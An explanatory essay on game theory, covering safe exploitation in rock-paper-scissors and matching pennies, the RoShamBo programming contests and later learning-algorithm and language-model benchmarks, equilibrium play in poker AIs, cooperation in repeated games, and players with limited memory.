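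In one version of rock-paper-scissors, players can also choose feather, which loses to the other three actions. If the opponent plays feather while the player is mixing the other three evenly, the player wins 1 point and the count rises to 1. The player can now risk that point by playing paper against an opponent who seems to favour rock. If the opponent plays rock, the count rises to 2. If the opponent plays scissors, the count returns to 0 and the player goes back to equilibrium play. The player has then lost the point won from feather but has still done no worse than the value of the game.

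Ordinary rock-paper-scissors has no gifts, because every move does equally well against an equilibrium player. The count of gifts therefore stays at zero, and the player never leaves equilibrium play.

Müller and colleagues get around this by accepting a small fixed loss. Their algorithm, adapted from one by Even-Dar and colleagues, plays the equilibrium almost all the time at first and gives a learning algorithm a small share of the choices. If the learner's regret could reach R, its initial share is 1/R, so the expected loss is at most 1. When equilibrium play has done much worse than some other strategy, the algorithm restarts the learner with double the share. By then the player has gained at least 1 over equilibrium play, so a loss of 2 in the next stage, the most possible, would leave a net loss of at most 1. In the stage after that, the player could lose 4 but would already have gained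 at least 3, and so on. The player's expected loss therefore never exceeds 1, which in Müller and colleagues' scoring is the difference between winning and losing a single round.

That protection makes the algorithm very slow. With their settings for 1,000 rounds of rock-paper-scissors, the learner starts with a share of only 1/141. Even if the opponent always played rock, that share would double only after about 560 rounds, and the player would win fewer than ten points in the whole match. In a match of a million rounds, the learner would take over completely within the first 250,000.

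In matching pennies, a player who tries to exploit a prediction risks losing as much as they could gain. Suppose the Matcher predicts heads and plays heads with probability (1 + λ)/2, where λ is between 0 and 1. On average, the Matcher wins λ if the prediction is right and loses λ if it is wrong. *Safe Exploitative Play with Untrusted Type Beliefs* (2024) proves that no strategy offers a better trade-off in this game.

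In larger games, the trade-off between exploiting an opponent and being exploitable can be more favorable. Michael Johanson, Martin Zinkevich and Michael Bowling proposed the restricted Nash response in 2008. The player assumes that the opponent follows a predicted strategy with probability p and otherwise plays as damagingly as possible, then solves for the equilibrium of that altered game. The result ranges from ordinary equilibrium play at p = 0 to the best response to the prediction at p = 1. *Safe Equilibrium* (2022) notes that some values in between make the player much less exploitable than the best response does, while giving up only a little of the gain from exploiting the opponent.

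A game like poker has thousands of separate decisions, so a player can depart from equilibrium where the opponent is weak and keep to it elsewhere. Pursue-Evade is too small for that. If Row predicts that Column plays Left 51 per cent of the time, the restricted Nash response switches from equilibrium play to always playing Right as p rises past 0.68.

*Agents That Certify Their Own Exploits* (2026) combines the two ideas for games small enough to solve. Its agent computes restricted responses to the opponent and calculates exactly how much each could lose to a best-responding opponent. Between hands, it adjusts the permitted loss according to its confidence.

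### The programming contests of 1999 and 2000

These guarantees are for the worst case. In 1999 Darse Billings of the University of Alberta organised a contest that tested how much programs could win from actual opponents. Each pair of programs played 1,000 rounds of rock-paper-scissors, and the organisers included some deliberately weak programs. Bédard-Couture and Kharma explain in *Playing Iterated Rock-Paper-Scissors with an Evolutionary Algorithm* that one ranking added up the points from all matches and another counted matches won, treating any margin of 50 points or less as a tie.

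Billings did not accept random play as an entry. He told entrants in *RoShamBo Programming Competition* (Billings, 1999) that it was "guaranteed to finish in the middle of the pack" because it could not exploit the weaker programs. Tim Dierks, a programmer, showed that the safety of random play also depends on the source of randomness. His unofficial program worked out the contest's random-number generator and won every round against the random player.

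In *Population-based Evaluation in Repeated Rock-Paper-Scissors* (2023), Lanctot, Schultz and colleagues later replayed matches among 43 programs, mostly from the first contest. The random player averaged 0.2 points per match and placed 27th. It ranked below the middle because a few very weak programs lost so heavily that most of the others finished above zero.

Dan Egnor's program Iocaine Powder won the 1999 contest. According to a contest report quoted by Boing Boing (2002), it finished first in all 25 tournaments of the open competition. It used several methods to predict the opponent's next move, including counting the opponent's past moves and searching the match for earlier sequences that resembled the latest rounds. It also applied each method to its own moves, since the opponent might be predicting those.

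As the essay *Rock Paper Scissors is not solved, in practice* explains, each method then produced six possible strategies. Suppose a method predicts rock.

| Whose move the method predicts as rock | Assumption about the opponent | Iocaine Powder's response |
|---|---|---|
| The opponent's | Plays rock | Paper |
| The opponent's | Anticipates paper and plays scissors | Rock |
| The opponent's | Anticipates rock and plays paper | Scissors |
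| Its own | Anticipates rock and plays paper | Scissors |
| Its own | Anticipates scissors and plays rock | Paper |
| Its own | Anticipates paper and plays scissors | Rock |

A seventh assumption would repeat one of these, because the moves beat each other in a circle. After every round, Iocaine Powder scored all the strategies, including those it had not used, and followed the one with the best record. This avoided the weakness of level-k reasoning, which requires knowing in advance how many steps ahead the opponent is thinking. It also scored random guessing, so it could fall back on random play when all its predictions were failing.

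Entrants to the second contest, in 2000, could study Iocaine Powder's code. The program still finished third, according to the International Computer Games Association's *Roshambo* page. The winner, Andrzej Nagorko's Greenberg, extended the same approach with better methods of searching past rounds.

RPSContest, a later online contest that began in 2011, ranks programs by the proportion of matches they win, whatever the margin. According to its *Frequently Asked Questions*, random play wins about 50 per cent of matches and the top entries win 80 to 90 per cent. Under this scoring, a tiny edge in each round is enough to win most matches if it lasts for 1,000 rounds.

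### Learning algorithms against the old programs

Lanctot and colleagues, most of them at Google DeepMind, turned the 43 programs into a benchmark for learning algorithms. They measured an algorithm's average score per match and its average loss to whichever of the 43 did best against it. They then subtracted the loss from the score to get a combined score. The loss underestimates true exploitability, because a program outside the group might beat the algorithm by more.

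One algorithm they tested, regret matching, plays each action with probability proportional to how much more that action would have earned than the player did, and never plays actions that would have earned less. Like multiplicative weights, it guarantees low regret against any single action. But algorithms of this kind can't exploit an opponent who cycles through rock, paper and scissors, because playing the same action in every round would only have broken even.

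Lanctot and colleagues tried two ways of giving regret-minimizing algorithms a memory. The simpler way was to run a separate copy of the algorithm for each possible recent history, which takes nine copies for one round of memory and 81 for two. The extra memory helped the algorithm find patterns, but each copy had fewer rounds to learn from, so strong opponents could win more against it.

Adding six rules to the list of actions worked better. One rule was to play whatever would beat the opponent's last move. By the formula for multiplicative weights, going from three options to nine raises the limit on regret over 1,000 rounds only from 47 to 66 points. An algorithm that used these rules and adapted quickly when the opponent changed earned nearly as much as regret matching with two rounds of memory, and its worst loss was about a tenth as large.

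They also gave the match record to Chinchilla, a DeepMind language model from 2022, and had their agent play whatever beat the model's prediction of the opponent's next move. The largest version scored well without any training on the game. An algorithm called PopRL scored higher, but it had trained against the same 43 programs it faced in the test. When the researchers trained a related algorithm on 33 of the programs and tested it on the other ten, it averaged 120 to 130 points, compared with about 220 when it had trained on all 43.

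In *Code-Space Response Oracles*, Hennes, Li and colleagues (2026) tested newer models on the same benchmark. They had Gemini 2.5 Pro, a Google model from 2025, write and revise programs that played against its own earlier programs. They also repeated the prediction experiment with Gemma 3, a smaller Google model. Neither approach matched Chinchilla's combined score.

| Player | Average score per match | Average loss to worst opponent | Combined score |
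|---|---|---|---|
| Greenberg (2000) | 288 | 4 | 285 |
| Iocaine Powder (1999) | 255 | 5 | 250 |
| PopRL, trained on the same programs | 258 | 11 | 247 |
| Chinchilla's predictions | 201 | 46 | 155 |
| Regret minimizer with six added rules | 165 | 16 | 149 |
| Gemma 3's predictions | 193 | 67 | 126 |
| Best programs written by Gemini 2.5 Pro | 160 | 38 | 122 |
| Regret matching, one round of memory | 165 | 76 | 88 |
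| Regret matching, two rounds of memory | 175 | 149 | 27 |
| Regret matching, no added memory | 48 | 27 | 21 |
| Random play | 0 | 1 | −1 |

Greenberg and Iocaine Powder earned more than almost every other player in the table and lost very little to the opponents they did worst against. A program can therefore exploit weak opponents without losing much to the strong ones in the table, although nobody has proved a guarantee for either program.

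In another of Hennes and colleagues' methods, a search procedure revised the programs that Gemini wrote. The programs' worst loss fell to 25 points, but their average score also fell, to 51. The procedure rewarded success against the strongest earlier programs, so programs gained little by exploiting weak ones.

A language model can also limit its losses without trying to exploit its opponent. *String Seed of Thought* (2025) had a model write out a random string and derive its move from that string. The model's average score was close to zero against ten strong rock-paper-scissors programs, even though the programs could see the full history of play.

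### Imitation

A much simpler rule, imitate-if-better, works in many games other than rock-paper-scissors. A player using it repeats their last action unless the opponent earned more in the last round, in which case they copy the opponent's action. In *Unbeatable imitation*, Duersch, Oechssler and Schipper (2012) studied this rule in symmetric two-player games, where both players have the same actions and payoffs. They asked when an opponent can use the imitator as a "money pump", with the opponent's lead growing without limit as the game continues.

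They proved that an opponent can keep gaining on an imitator indefinitely if and only if the game's relative payoffs, meaning the differences between the players' payoffs, have a rock-paper-scissors structure. An imitator changes action only after being beaten, and then adopts the action that won. To gain again, the opponent needs another action that beats that one. If the actions beat each other in a circle, the opponent always has one. For example, an imitator who loses with rock to paper plays paper next and loses to scissors, then plays scissors and loses to rock. Without such a circle, the opponent eventually runs out of winning actions.

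Competition between two firms shows how the opponent runs out of chances to earn more than the imitator. Suppose each firm produces 3, 4 or 6 units at no cost, and the price is 12 minus their total output. The table lists the imitator's profit first.

| Imitator ↓ / Rival → | 3 units | 4 units | 6 units |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 units | 18, 18 | 15, 20 | 9, 18 |
| 4 units | 20, 15 | 16, 16 | 8, 12 |
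| 6 units | 18, 9 | 12, 8 | 0, 0 |

If the imitator starts at 3, the rival can produce 4 and gain a lead of 5. The imitator copies this, and the rival can then produce 6 and gain another 4. Once the imitator has copied that, the rival cannot earn more than the imitator in any later round, and its lead cannot exceed 9 however long they play.

An imitator that is unbeatable in this sense can still earn little. In equilibrium, each firm produces 4 and earns 16. If the rival and the imitator both keep producing 6, both earn nothing. But if the rival best responds by producing 3, the imitator earns 18 per round, more than the equilibrium profit.

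An earlier version, Duersch, Oechssler and Schipper (2010), lists games where imitation is hard to beat, including price competition, public goods games and all symmetric games with two actions. Matching pennies is not on that list because its two roles have different payoffs. A Matcher who copies the opponent after losing switches actions after every loss and stays after every win. A Mismatcher who does so never switches, because the Mismatcher loses only when the two actions are already the same. An opponent who notices the pattern can win every round against either.

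### Why equilibrium play wins at poker

Billings (2000), who organised the rock-paper-scissors contests, predicted that programs would probably need to model their opponents to reach world class at poker. The programs that reached that level instead approximated an equilibrium by playing against themselves, then made little or no attempt to exploit the people they faced.

Libratus, built by Noam Brown and Tuomas Sandholm at Carnegie Mellon University, beat four leading professionals at two-player no-limit Texas hold'em in 2017. Over 120,000 hands, it won an average of 14.7 big blinds per 100 hands (the big blind is the larger of the game's two compulsory opening bets). Each night it worked out better responses to bet sizes that the professionals had used and its own strategy had not covered. These updates were meant to repair weaknesses in its approximation of the equilibrium, not to exploit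 the professionals' habits.

In 2019 Brown and Sandholm's Pluribus played six-player poker against five professionals at a time. It won 4.8 big blinds per 100 hands over 10,000 hands, with a standard error of 2.5. With six players, an equilibrium strategy doesn't guarantee at least breaking even on average, as it does with two, so the evidence for Pluribus's approach is its results.

Equilibrium play can win at poker because, unlike rock-paper-scissors, poker has many plays that lose money even against an equilibrium player, such as folding an unbeatable hand. The game is so complicated that even professionals make smaller mistakes of this kind, and the losses add up over thousands of hands.

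But some common poker mistakes lose nothing against an equilibrium player. Suppose there are 100 chips in the pot and one betting decision remains. The bettor has either an unbeatable hand or a worthless one, and the opponent's hand can beat only a bluff. If the bettor bets 100 chips, the equilibrium strategy is to bluff once for every two bets with an unbeatable hand. If the opponent folds, the bettor wins the 100 chips in the pot. If the opponent calls, the bettor wins 200 chips two times in three and loses 100 chips one time in three, for an average gain of 100 chips. An opponent who folds too often therefore loses no more than one who calls.

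Poker players call the equilibrium approach "game-theory optimal", or GTO, and contrast it with exploitative play, which departs from equilibrium to profit from a particular opponent's mistakes. Suppose a player bluffs by betting 100 chips into a pot of 100, and the opponent folds 70 per cent of the time. Each bluff earns an average of 0.7 × 100 − 0.3 × 100 = 40 chips, whereas giving up the hand earns nothing, so an exploitative player would bluff with every worthless hand. As in matching pennies, this strategy can itself be exploited, because an opponent who catches on and always calls will win 100 chips from every bluff.

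Calling with a hand that can't beat even a bluff is a different kind of mistake, and it loses the opponent 100 chips every time. An equilibrium player wins those chips without having to notice the habit.

Programs that approximate equilibrium remain the standard for testing other poker players. *GTO Wizard Benchmark* (2026) gives researchers access to a commercial program for two-player no-limit hold'em. That program has beaten Slumbot, a near-equilibrium program that once won the Annual Computer Poker Competition.

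Short matches reveal little about how well language models play. In *Implicit Strategic Optimization* (2026), nine models each played 100 hands against Slumbot. Qwen3-1.7B, a very small model, won 2.8 big blinds per hand, while OpenAI's GPT-5 won 0.1. Results in this form of poker typically vary from hand to hand by ten big blinds or more, so an average over 100 hands has a standard error of at least one big blind per hand, which is about seven times Libratus's winning margin.

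*PokerSkill* (2026) reports that language models can play poker at expert level without poker training or a solver, a program that computes near-equilibrium strategies.

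## Simple rules that pay both players more than equilibrium

Outside constant-sum games, all the players can earn more than equilibrium at once, sometimes with very simple rules.

In Zhou's version of rock-paper-scissors (a points for a win, 1 for a tie and 0 for a loss), the players' total depends on how often they tie, unless a = 2. If a fraction τ of rounds end in ties, their average payoff is

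(1 + a)/3 + (a − 2) × (1/6 − τ/2).

The first part of the formula is the equilibrium payoff. The second part is zero if a third of rounds are ties, as in equilibrium. Players earn more than in equilibrium by tying less often when a is above 2, and by tying more often when a is below 2. The formula doesn't depend on how often they choose each action, so players can use all three equally often and still earn more or less than in equilibrium.

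### Sixty groups of six

In *Social cycling and conditional responses in the Rock-Paper-Scissors game*, Wang, Xu and Zhou (2014) divided 360 students at Zhejiang University into 60 groups of six. In each of 300 rounds, a computer randomly paired the members of each group, and after playing, the students saw their opponent's choice and their own payoff. The prize for a win was 1.1, 2, 4, 9 or 100 points, with twelve groups at each value. The cash value of a point varied with the prize, so that equilibrium play would earn about 50 yuan in every group.

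Students chose rock 36 per cent of the time, paper 33 per cent and scissors 32 per cent, excluding one unusual group. These proportions are close to equilibrium, but the order of play was not random. The most common action in a group tended to shift from rock to paper to scissors and back to rock, with each cycle taking 32 to 56 rounds on average, depending on the prize. The cycles did not fade in the second half of the experiment. Players using the equilibrium strategy would not produce these cycles, because their choices don't depend on earlier rounds.

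Wang and colleagues explained the cycles with a model of conditional responses, in which the probabilities of repeating the last action or switching to each of the others depend on whether the player won, lost or tied. They took these probabilities from the students' choices. Winners tended to repeat, and when the prize was 2 or more, losers tended to switch to the action that would have beaten their opponent's. With a prize of 2, the model predicted 0.026 cycles per round, and the students produced 0.027. The predictions for the other prizes were also close.

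Cycles can arise even if players who switch have no preference between the other two actions, as long as losers switch more often than winners. When rock is slightly too common, paper players win more often and tend to stay, while scissors players lose more often and tend to leave, so paper becomes the most common action.

### What the rules could earn and what students earned

Wang and colleagues also calculated what 2.4 billion randomly chosen conditional responses would earn if all six players used the same one. On average, these rules earned 0.0085 × (a − 2) points per round less than equilibrium, because about 35 per cent of rounds were ties. The best rule reduced ties to about 26 per cent and earned 0.035 × (a − 2) more than equilibrium, a gain of about 10 per cent when the prize, a, is 100 and 4 per cent when it is 4.

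Under the best rule, players repeat their action more than 99 per cent of the time after a win or loss, but change it about 18 per cent of the time after a tie. This tends to spread the group evenly over the three actions. When two players use each action, each player ties with only one of five possible opponents, and with so few ties, players seldom change action.

The students came nowhere near this gain. The last three columns of the table show differences from the equilibrium payoff, in points per round.

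| Prize for winning | Equilibrium payoff | Average random rule | Students | Best rule |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 1.67 | −0.02 | +0.004 | +0.07 |
| 9 | 3.33 | −0.06 | +0.01 | +0.25 |
| 100 | 33.67 | −0.83 | +0.05 | +3.43 |

Luck could easily produce surpluses as small as the students', so it is doubtful that they show students adjusting their responses to earn more, as Wang and colleagues concluded. With a prize of 4, chance variation in the number of ties would typically move the average by about 0.005 points. The surplus of 0.009 at a prize of 1.1 is harder to attribute to luck, but it doesn't require skill. Randomly chosen rules would earn about 0.008 more than equilibrium there, because they produce extra ties, which are valuable when the prize is small.

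The unusual group, which had a prize of 1.1, did much better. After 72 rounds, all six members settled on rock and never changed again, so they tied every round and each earned 1 point per round, 43 per cent more than the equilibrium payoff of 0.7. Any of them could have gained another 0.1 points by playing paper for a round, but nobody did.

### Whether a selfish player would follow the rule

The calculated gain of 10 per cent assumes that everyone follows the same rule. A player can sometimes do better by breaking the rule, so the calculation does not show that following it is in each player's interest.

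Suppose a group using the best rule has settled into two players per action. A rock player then faces one rock player, two paper players and two scissors players. If this player switched to scissors for a round, they would still win two times in five but lose only once in five instead of twice. They would gain 0.2 points on average if the others kept playing the same action, as they usually do under this rule, and the rule includes no punishment for switching. But students in the experiment saw only their own opponent's choice, so they would have had trouble knowing how the group was divided.

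Selfish players can do more damage when the same two people meet every round. Another of the best rules Wang and colleagues found is a form of win-stay, lose-shift in which the loser usually switches to the action that beats the winner's. Suppose both players always follow it. If paper beats rock in one round, scissors beats paper in the next, then rock beats scissors, and so on. The players take turns winning and never tie again, so each averages a/2 points per round, or 2 when the prize is 4. But a player who has just won with paper can expect scissors next and play rock instead of staying with paper. A player who keeps doing this wins every round, and the other scores nothing.

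### The cooperation trap

In *Optimal cooperation-trap strategies for the iterated Rock-Paper-Scissors game*, Bi and Zhou (2014) designed strategies that let a player benefit from the opponent's selfishness, because the opponent's best response is also good for that player.

With a prize of 4, the simplest version requires no memory. X plays rock slightly more than four times in seven, scissors the rest of the time, and never paper. Y's best response is to play paper every round, which earns Y about 2.29 points and X about 1.71. Both earn more than the equilibrium payoff of 1.67, but Y gets most of the gain. For prizes between about 1.37 and 3.73, X earns less with this version than in equilibrium.

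Zhou later described a version that divides the gain equally. As long as Y plays paper, X plays rock half the time and scissors the other half. The table shows the average payoffs in one such round when the prize is 4.

| Y's action | Y's payoff | X's payoff |
|---|---|---|
| Paper | 2 | 2 |
| Rock | 2.5 | 0.5 |
| Scissors | 0.5 | 2.5 |

Y is tempted to play rock, which gains 0.5 points. If Y does so, X punishes Y by playing the equilibrium strategy for the next two rounds and then returns to cooperation. Y earns 1.67 points in each punishment round instead of 2, so Y loses 0.67 points over the two rounds, more than Y gained. With only one punishment round, Y would lose 0.33 points, less than the gain from playing rock.

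For any prize above 2, Y gains half a point by playing rock and loses (a − 2)/6 points in each round of punishment. X therefore needs to punish Y for 3/(a − 2) rounds, rounded up. One round is enough when the prize is 5 or more, but 30 are needed when it is 2.1. When the prize is below 2, the players cooperate by both continuing to choose the same action. With a prize of 1.1, a player who stops cooperating gains 0.1 points and loses 0.3 in each round of punishment, so one round is enough.

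X bears most of the risk. With a prize of 4, a Y who plays rock whenever X is cooperating averages 1.94 points per round, but X averages only 1.28. X does better than equilibrium only if Y plays paper in more than 78 per cent of the rounds in which X cooperates. Y has little reason to switch to paper, because always playing it would earn only 0.06 points more per round, and the experiments with predictable opponents showed that people often miss advantages that small. A longer punishment makes the incentive clearer. If it lasts six rounds, persistently playing rock earns Y only 1.79 points per round.

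### Equilibria of the repeated game

X also has a reason to deviate, because if Y always plays paper, X can play scissors every round and earn 4 points instead of 2. Bi and Zhou acknowledge that X must not exploit Y too much, and suggest that Y would punish X for it. Without that punishment, X's trap is not a best response to Y's play, so the two strategies are not an equilibrium of the repeated game. Y may also find it hard to tell when to punish, because an X who sticks to the trap will still play scissors five times in a row by chance one time in 32.

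The players can solve this problem by openly taking turns winning. Suppose Y always plays paper and X alternates between rock and scissors. Each player wins every other round, averages 2 points, and can see immediately if the other breaks the pattern. If either does, both play the stage-game equilibrium from then on.

A player whose turn it is to lose can win 4 points by breaking the pattern, but is then punished by averaging 1.67 instead of 2 in later rounds. If there is always at least about a 90 per cent chance of another round, the player does better by continuing to take turns. Neither player can gain by abandoning the punishment, because it is also an equilibrium. Taking turns is therefore an equilibrium of the whole repeated game.

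Folk theorems generalise this result. In a two-player game with no known last round, players who care enough about future payoffs can sustain almost any pair of average payoffs that their actions can produce, provided each gets more than the lowest payoff the opponent could hold them to if they responded as well as possible. *Regret Minimization with Adaptive Opponents in Repeated Games* (2026) mentions the best-known example, the repeated prisoner's dilemma. In a single round, each player does better by defecting, although both get more if both cooperate than if both defect. The repeated game has an equilibrium that gives both players much more than constant defection.

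In rock-paper-scissors, the stage-game equilibrium gives each player that lowest payoff. Against any action X chooses, Y's three actions earn 0, 1 and a in some order, so they average (1 + a)/3 and Y's best action must earn at least that much. No equilibrium of the repeated game can give a player less on average, so playing the stage-game equilibrium in every round is the equilibrium with the lowest payoff. Players who take turns earn more, but they are still playing an equilibrium of the repeated game.

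The argument changes if everyone knows which round is the last, because no future punishment can deter selfish play in that round. Rational players will then use the stage-game equilibrium in the last round, so they have nothing to gain by cooperating in the round before, and the same reasoning continues back to the first round. Wang and colleagues' students knew that they would play 300 rounds, yet the group that settled on rock kept cooperating to the end. Its members earned more than they would have if they had all followed this reasoning.

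### When drifting away from equilibrium pays

A group can also earn more than equilibrium without trying to cooperate. If several members start to favour the same action, they will tie with each other more often. When the prize is below 2, a tie is worth more than the average of a win and a loss, so these members earn more than those who play the equilibrium strategy, and others may start to copy them. When the prize is above 2, they earn less and the shift towards that action tends to die out, in which case the equilibrium is called evolutionarily stable.

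*An experimental investigation of evolutionary dynamics in the Rock-Paper-Scissors game* (Hoffman, Suetens and colleagues, 2015) tested this with 360 students in groups of twelve. In each of 100 rounds, every student played one choice against all eleven others. The researchers counted how many students would have had to switch to produce an even split of four per action. Under equilibrium play, this number would average 1.9, and a group's average would fall between 1.7 and 2.1 about 95 per cent of the time.

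Nine of the ten groups with a prize of 1.1 were above that range, while 19 of the 20 groups with prizes of 2 or 4 were within it and one was below. The groups with the small prize remained further from an even split than the others in the last 50 rounds, so slow learning alone doesn't explain the difference. Their uneven choices probably raised their earnings a little by producing more ties.

Cason, Friedman and Hopkins (2013) measured earnings in *Cycles and Instability in a Rock-Paper-Scissors Population Game*. Their 88 students played in groups of eight, and each student's payoff depended on the group's average choices. A coloured map showed students which choices were currently paying best. In some versions, students could adjust their choices continuously during each three-minute period, and in others they chose once every nine seconds.

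Students played three games with the same equilibrium payoff, 48 points. In two of them, ties paid better than the average of a win and a loss, which made the equilibrium unstable. Students averaged between 48.8 and 50.7 points in these two games, depending on how they could adjust their choices. These averages were 2 to 6 per cent above equilibrium, and the difference was statistically significant in every version. In the third game, which had a stable equilibrium, students averaged between 47.6 and 48.0 points.

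When students could adjust continuously, their choices cycled in the stable game too, although theory predicted the cycles would fade. Cycling therefore does not raise earnings by itself. These results are better evidence that ordinary players can outperform equilibrium than Wang and colleagues' calculation is, because the students actually earned the extra points without being told to follow a shared rule.

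### Learning rules that earn more than equilibrium

Some learning rules also earn every player more than equilibrium play does. In *Payoff Performance of Fictitious Play*, Ostrovski and van Strien (2013) studied games where both players use fictitious play, meaning that each player best responds to the proportions in the opponent's past choices. The table shows one of their example games, with Row's payoff first in each cell.

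| Row ↓ / Column → | A | B | C |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1, −0.5 | 0, 1 | 0.5, 0 |
| B | 0.5, 0 | 1, −0.5 | 0, 1 |
| C | 0, 1 | 0.5, 0 | 1, −0.5 |

In the only equilibrium, both players use each action a third of the time, so Row averages 0.5 points and Column about 0.17. Against any action Column chooses, Row's three actions earn 0, 0.5 and 1 in some order, so their average against Column's whole record is always 0.5. Unless Column has used all three actions equally, at least one of Row's actions would have averaged more than 0.5 against that record.

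Ostrovski and van Strien's result applies to continuous fictitious play, in which players adjust constantly instead of choosing once per round. In the long run, each player earns as much as the best single action would have earned against the opponent's past choices. Row therefore averages at least 0.5 and Column at least 0.17. In this game, both earn strictly more than that unless they start at equilibrium and stay there. As each player responds to the other, their choices move around the table and land on cells worth 1 point in total more often, and cells worth 0.5 less often, than at equilibrium.

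This guarantee does not apply to fictitious play in ordinary rounds, which an opponent can exploit, as in the earlier matching pennies example.

Changing the payoffs can also change how play compares with equilibrium, even if the players behave the same way. Suppose Row receives a bonus whenever Column plays A. The bonus doesn't depend on Row's action, so it gives Row no reason to choose differently. Ostrovski and van Strien show that suitable bonuses of this kind can turn any two-player game whose only equilibrium uses every action into one where continuous fictitious play earns both players more than equilibrium. They needed a computer search to find a game where it earns both players less (about −0.5 and −0.25 points, compared with 0 in equilibrium), and they conjecture that such games are rare.

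### Three players in a circle

The gain can be much larger with three players. *Beyond the Nash Equilibrium Barrier*, by Kleinberg, Ligett and colleagues, studies a version of matching pennies in which three players sit in a circle and each tries to mismatch the player before them. A player gets 0 for matching, 1 for playing heads against tails, and M, which is greater than 1, for playing tails against heads.

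If M is 9, each player shows heads 10 per cent of the time in equilibrium and averages 0.9 points, for a total of 2.7. Three players cannot all mismatch the one before them, since there are only two actions. At best, one gets 9 points, one gets 1 and one gets nothing.

The players keep that total of 10 by playing simple best responses. In the table, Player 1 responds to Player 3, Player 2 to Player 1, and Player 3 to Player 2. After each round, the player who earned nothing switches actions.

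| Round | Player 1 | Player 2 | Player 3 | Payoffs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Heads | Heads | Tails | 1, 0, 9 |
| 2 | Heads | Tails | Tails | 1, 9, 0 |
| 3 | Heads | Tails | Heads | 0, 9, 1 |
| 4 | Tails | Tails | Heads | 9, 0, 1 |

Kleinberg and colleagues proved that players who use multiplicative weights with very small adjustments also approach this cycle, unless they all start with the same probability of heads. Their total approaches 10 points, nearly four times the equilibrium total. Low regret ensures that each player's long-run average is at least 0.9, but the result doesn't guarantee equal shares.

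Learning can produce such gains because it correlates the players' choices. *The Economics of No-regret Learning Algorithms* (2026) notes that players in a mixed equilibrium randomise independently, whereas learning in repeated games does not generally produce independent choices quickly. In the three-player game, this correlation keeps the players from all choosing the same action, which would leave everyone with nothing.

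### Learning rules that earn less

Low regret alone does not guarantee a gain over equilibrium. According to Ligett and Piliouras (2011), natural learning algorithms can sometimes do better than the best equilibrium, but in the worst case low-regret play does no better than the worst equilibrium. The choice of algorithm also matters because, as *Can a Learner Regret Using a No-Regret Algorithm?* (2026) points out, two low-regret learners can earn different long-run averages in the same environment. The paper also modifies the continuous rule that Kleinberg and colleagues studied so that it anticipates changes in payoffs, and proves that the modified rule never does worse than the original in the long run.

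Learning can also be far worse than equilibrium. In *Paradoxes of Game Theoretic Equilibria and Price of Anarchy*, Piliouras, Gemp and colleagues (2026) studied games in which people compete for shared resources such as roads. They proved that common learning rules can make average delays in some of these games 2^p times the lowest possible, where p measures how steeply delays rise with traffic.

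When drivers choose between two identical roads, they divide evenly in equilibrium. But if everyone reacts strongly to the last delay, they may all move to the emptier road at once, find it congested and all move back. If delays rise with the fourth power of traffic, each driver's delay is 16 times as long when everyone takes one road as when they split evenly. Smaller adjustments can prevent these swings, but they make drivers slower to respond to delays.

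## Players with limited memory, computing time or randomness

Some players depart from equilibrium because they cannot do the calculations needed to find it. Others lack the memory or randomness that playing it can require, which can let an opponent win more than the value of the game.

### Finding an equilibrium

A computer can find an equilibrium of a two-player constant-sum game by linear programming, a standard method for maximizing a quantity subject to a list of linear constraints. In Pursue-Evade, Row needs the largest v for which some probability r of playing Left satisfies

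r ≥ v and 2(1 − r) ≥ v.

Each of Column's actions adds one constraint, and the answer is again r = v = 2/3. Computing time grows only as a power of the size of the payoff table, so games with thousands of actions are manageable.

Equilibria are harder to find in games that are not constant-sum. Budinich and Fortnow (2018), in *Repeated Matching Pennies with Limited Randomness*, cite strong evidence that finding an equilibrium is computationally difficult in general. The problem is PPAD-complete, even with two players. PPAD is a class of search problems that always have a solution, and a fast method for any PPAD-complete problem would give fast methods for the whole class. Most computer scientists doubt that such a method exists.

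A constant-sum game can also have a payoff table too large to write down. In ten rounds of matching pennies, each player has 2^1023 strategies, a number with 308 digits, even if strategies depend only on the opponent's past choices. Neyman notes in *Cooperation, Repetition, and Automata* that for a hundred rounds of a game with two actions, the number of strategies would have more digits than there are letters in all the world's books. Matching pennies can be solved without the table because the equilibrium is to toss a coin every round, but no similarly simple solution is known for chess.

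Even a known equilibrium may be too hard to play. Ben-Sasson, Kalai and Kalai, in *An Approach to Bounded Rationality*, describe a game in which Player 1 names a large number and Player 2 wins by finding its prime factors. Player 2 always wins in theory, but will nearly always lose in practice if factoring is as hard as cryptographers assume.

It is therefore fair to say that players of chess and many other large games cannot compute the equilibrium, but this is not true of people playing matching pennies or rock-paper-scissors.

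### How much memory it takes to beat a forgetful player

Theorists often model a player with limited memory as a finite automaton, which has a fixed number of states. Each state specifies an action, and a transition rule determines the next state based on the opponent's action. A Matcher who plays win-stay, lose-shift needs only two states.

| State | Action | Next state if the opponent plays heads | Next state if the opponent plays tails |
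|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (start) | Heads | 1 | 2 |
| 2 | Tails | 1 | 2 |

A Mismatcher who plays tails, heads, tails, heads and so on also needs two states, and wins every round.

The Matcher can guard against this by picking an automaton at random before the match. With an n-state automaton, a player can toss a coin n times in advance, assign one result to each state, and repeat that sequence for the whole match. An opponent who knew the sequence would win every round, but there are 2^n possible sequences.

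Ben-Porath (1991), in *Repeated Games with Finite Automata*, proved that drawing moves in advance, in the equilibrium proportions, is a good defence in any two-player constant-sum game. If the player has n states and the opponent has m, the player's guaranteed average payoff approaches the value of the game as n grows, provided (log m)/n shrinks to zero. An opponent with n² states, or even n^100, therefore gains nothing in the limit.

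Suppose the player has 1,000 states and the opponent has a million. Each time the sequence begins again, the opponent's current state determines how the opponent will play the next 1,000 rounds against this sequence. Because coin tosses produced the sequence, the chance of winning 600 or more of those rounds from any particular state is less than one in a billion. The chance that even one of the million states does so well is less than one in a thousand. The opponent therefore cannot average much more than 0.2 of a stake per round, however long the match.

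A much larger automaton can beat the player's. Ben-Porath's construction lists every automaton the player might be using, best responds to the first, and moves down the list whenever a prediction fails. Against a ten-state player in matching pennies, this method could need about 10^25 states. Makarov (2020), in *Playing odds and evens with finite automata*, reduced the number of states by noticing that an opponent trying to win every round needs to know only how the player behaves while losing. His construction needs fewer than a billion states in the ten-state case, and his lower bound implies that no automaton with fewer than 990 states can beat every ten-state player. Neyman and Spencer (2008), in *Complexity and Effective Prediction*, showed that near-perfect prediction of an n-state player in matching pennies takes roughly 2^n states when n is large.

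This requirement is modest. A device with b bits of memory has 2^b states (20 bits give about a million), so the opponent needs only about as many bits as the player has states. Someone with a pencil could write down 1,000 choices, notice that the sequence had started to repeat, and win from then on.

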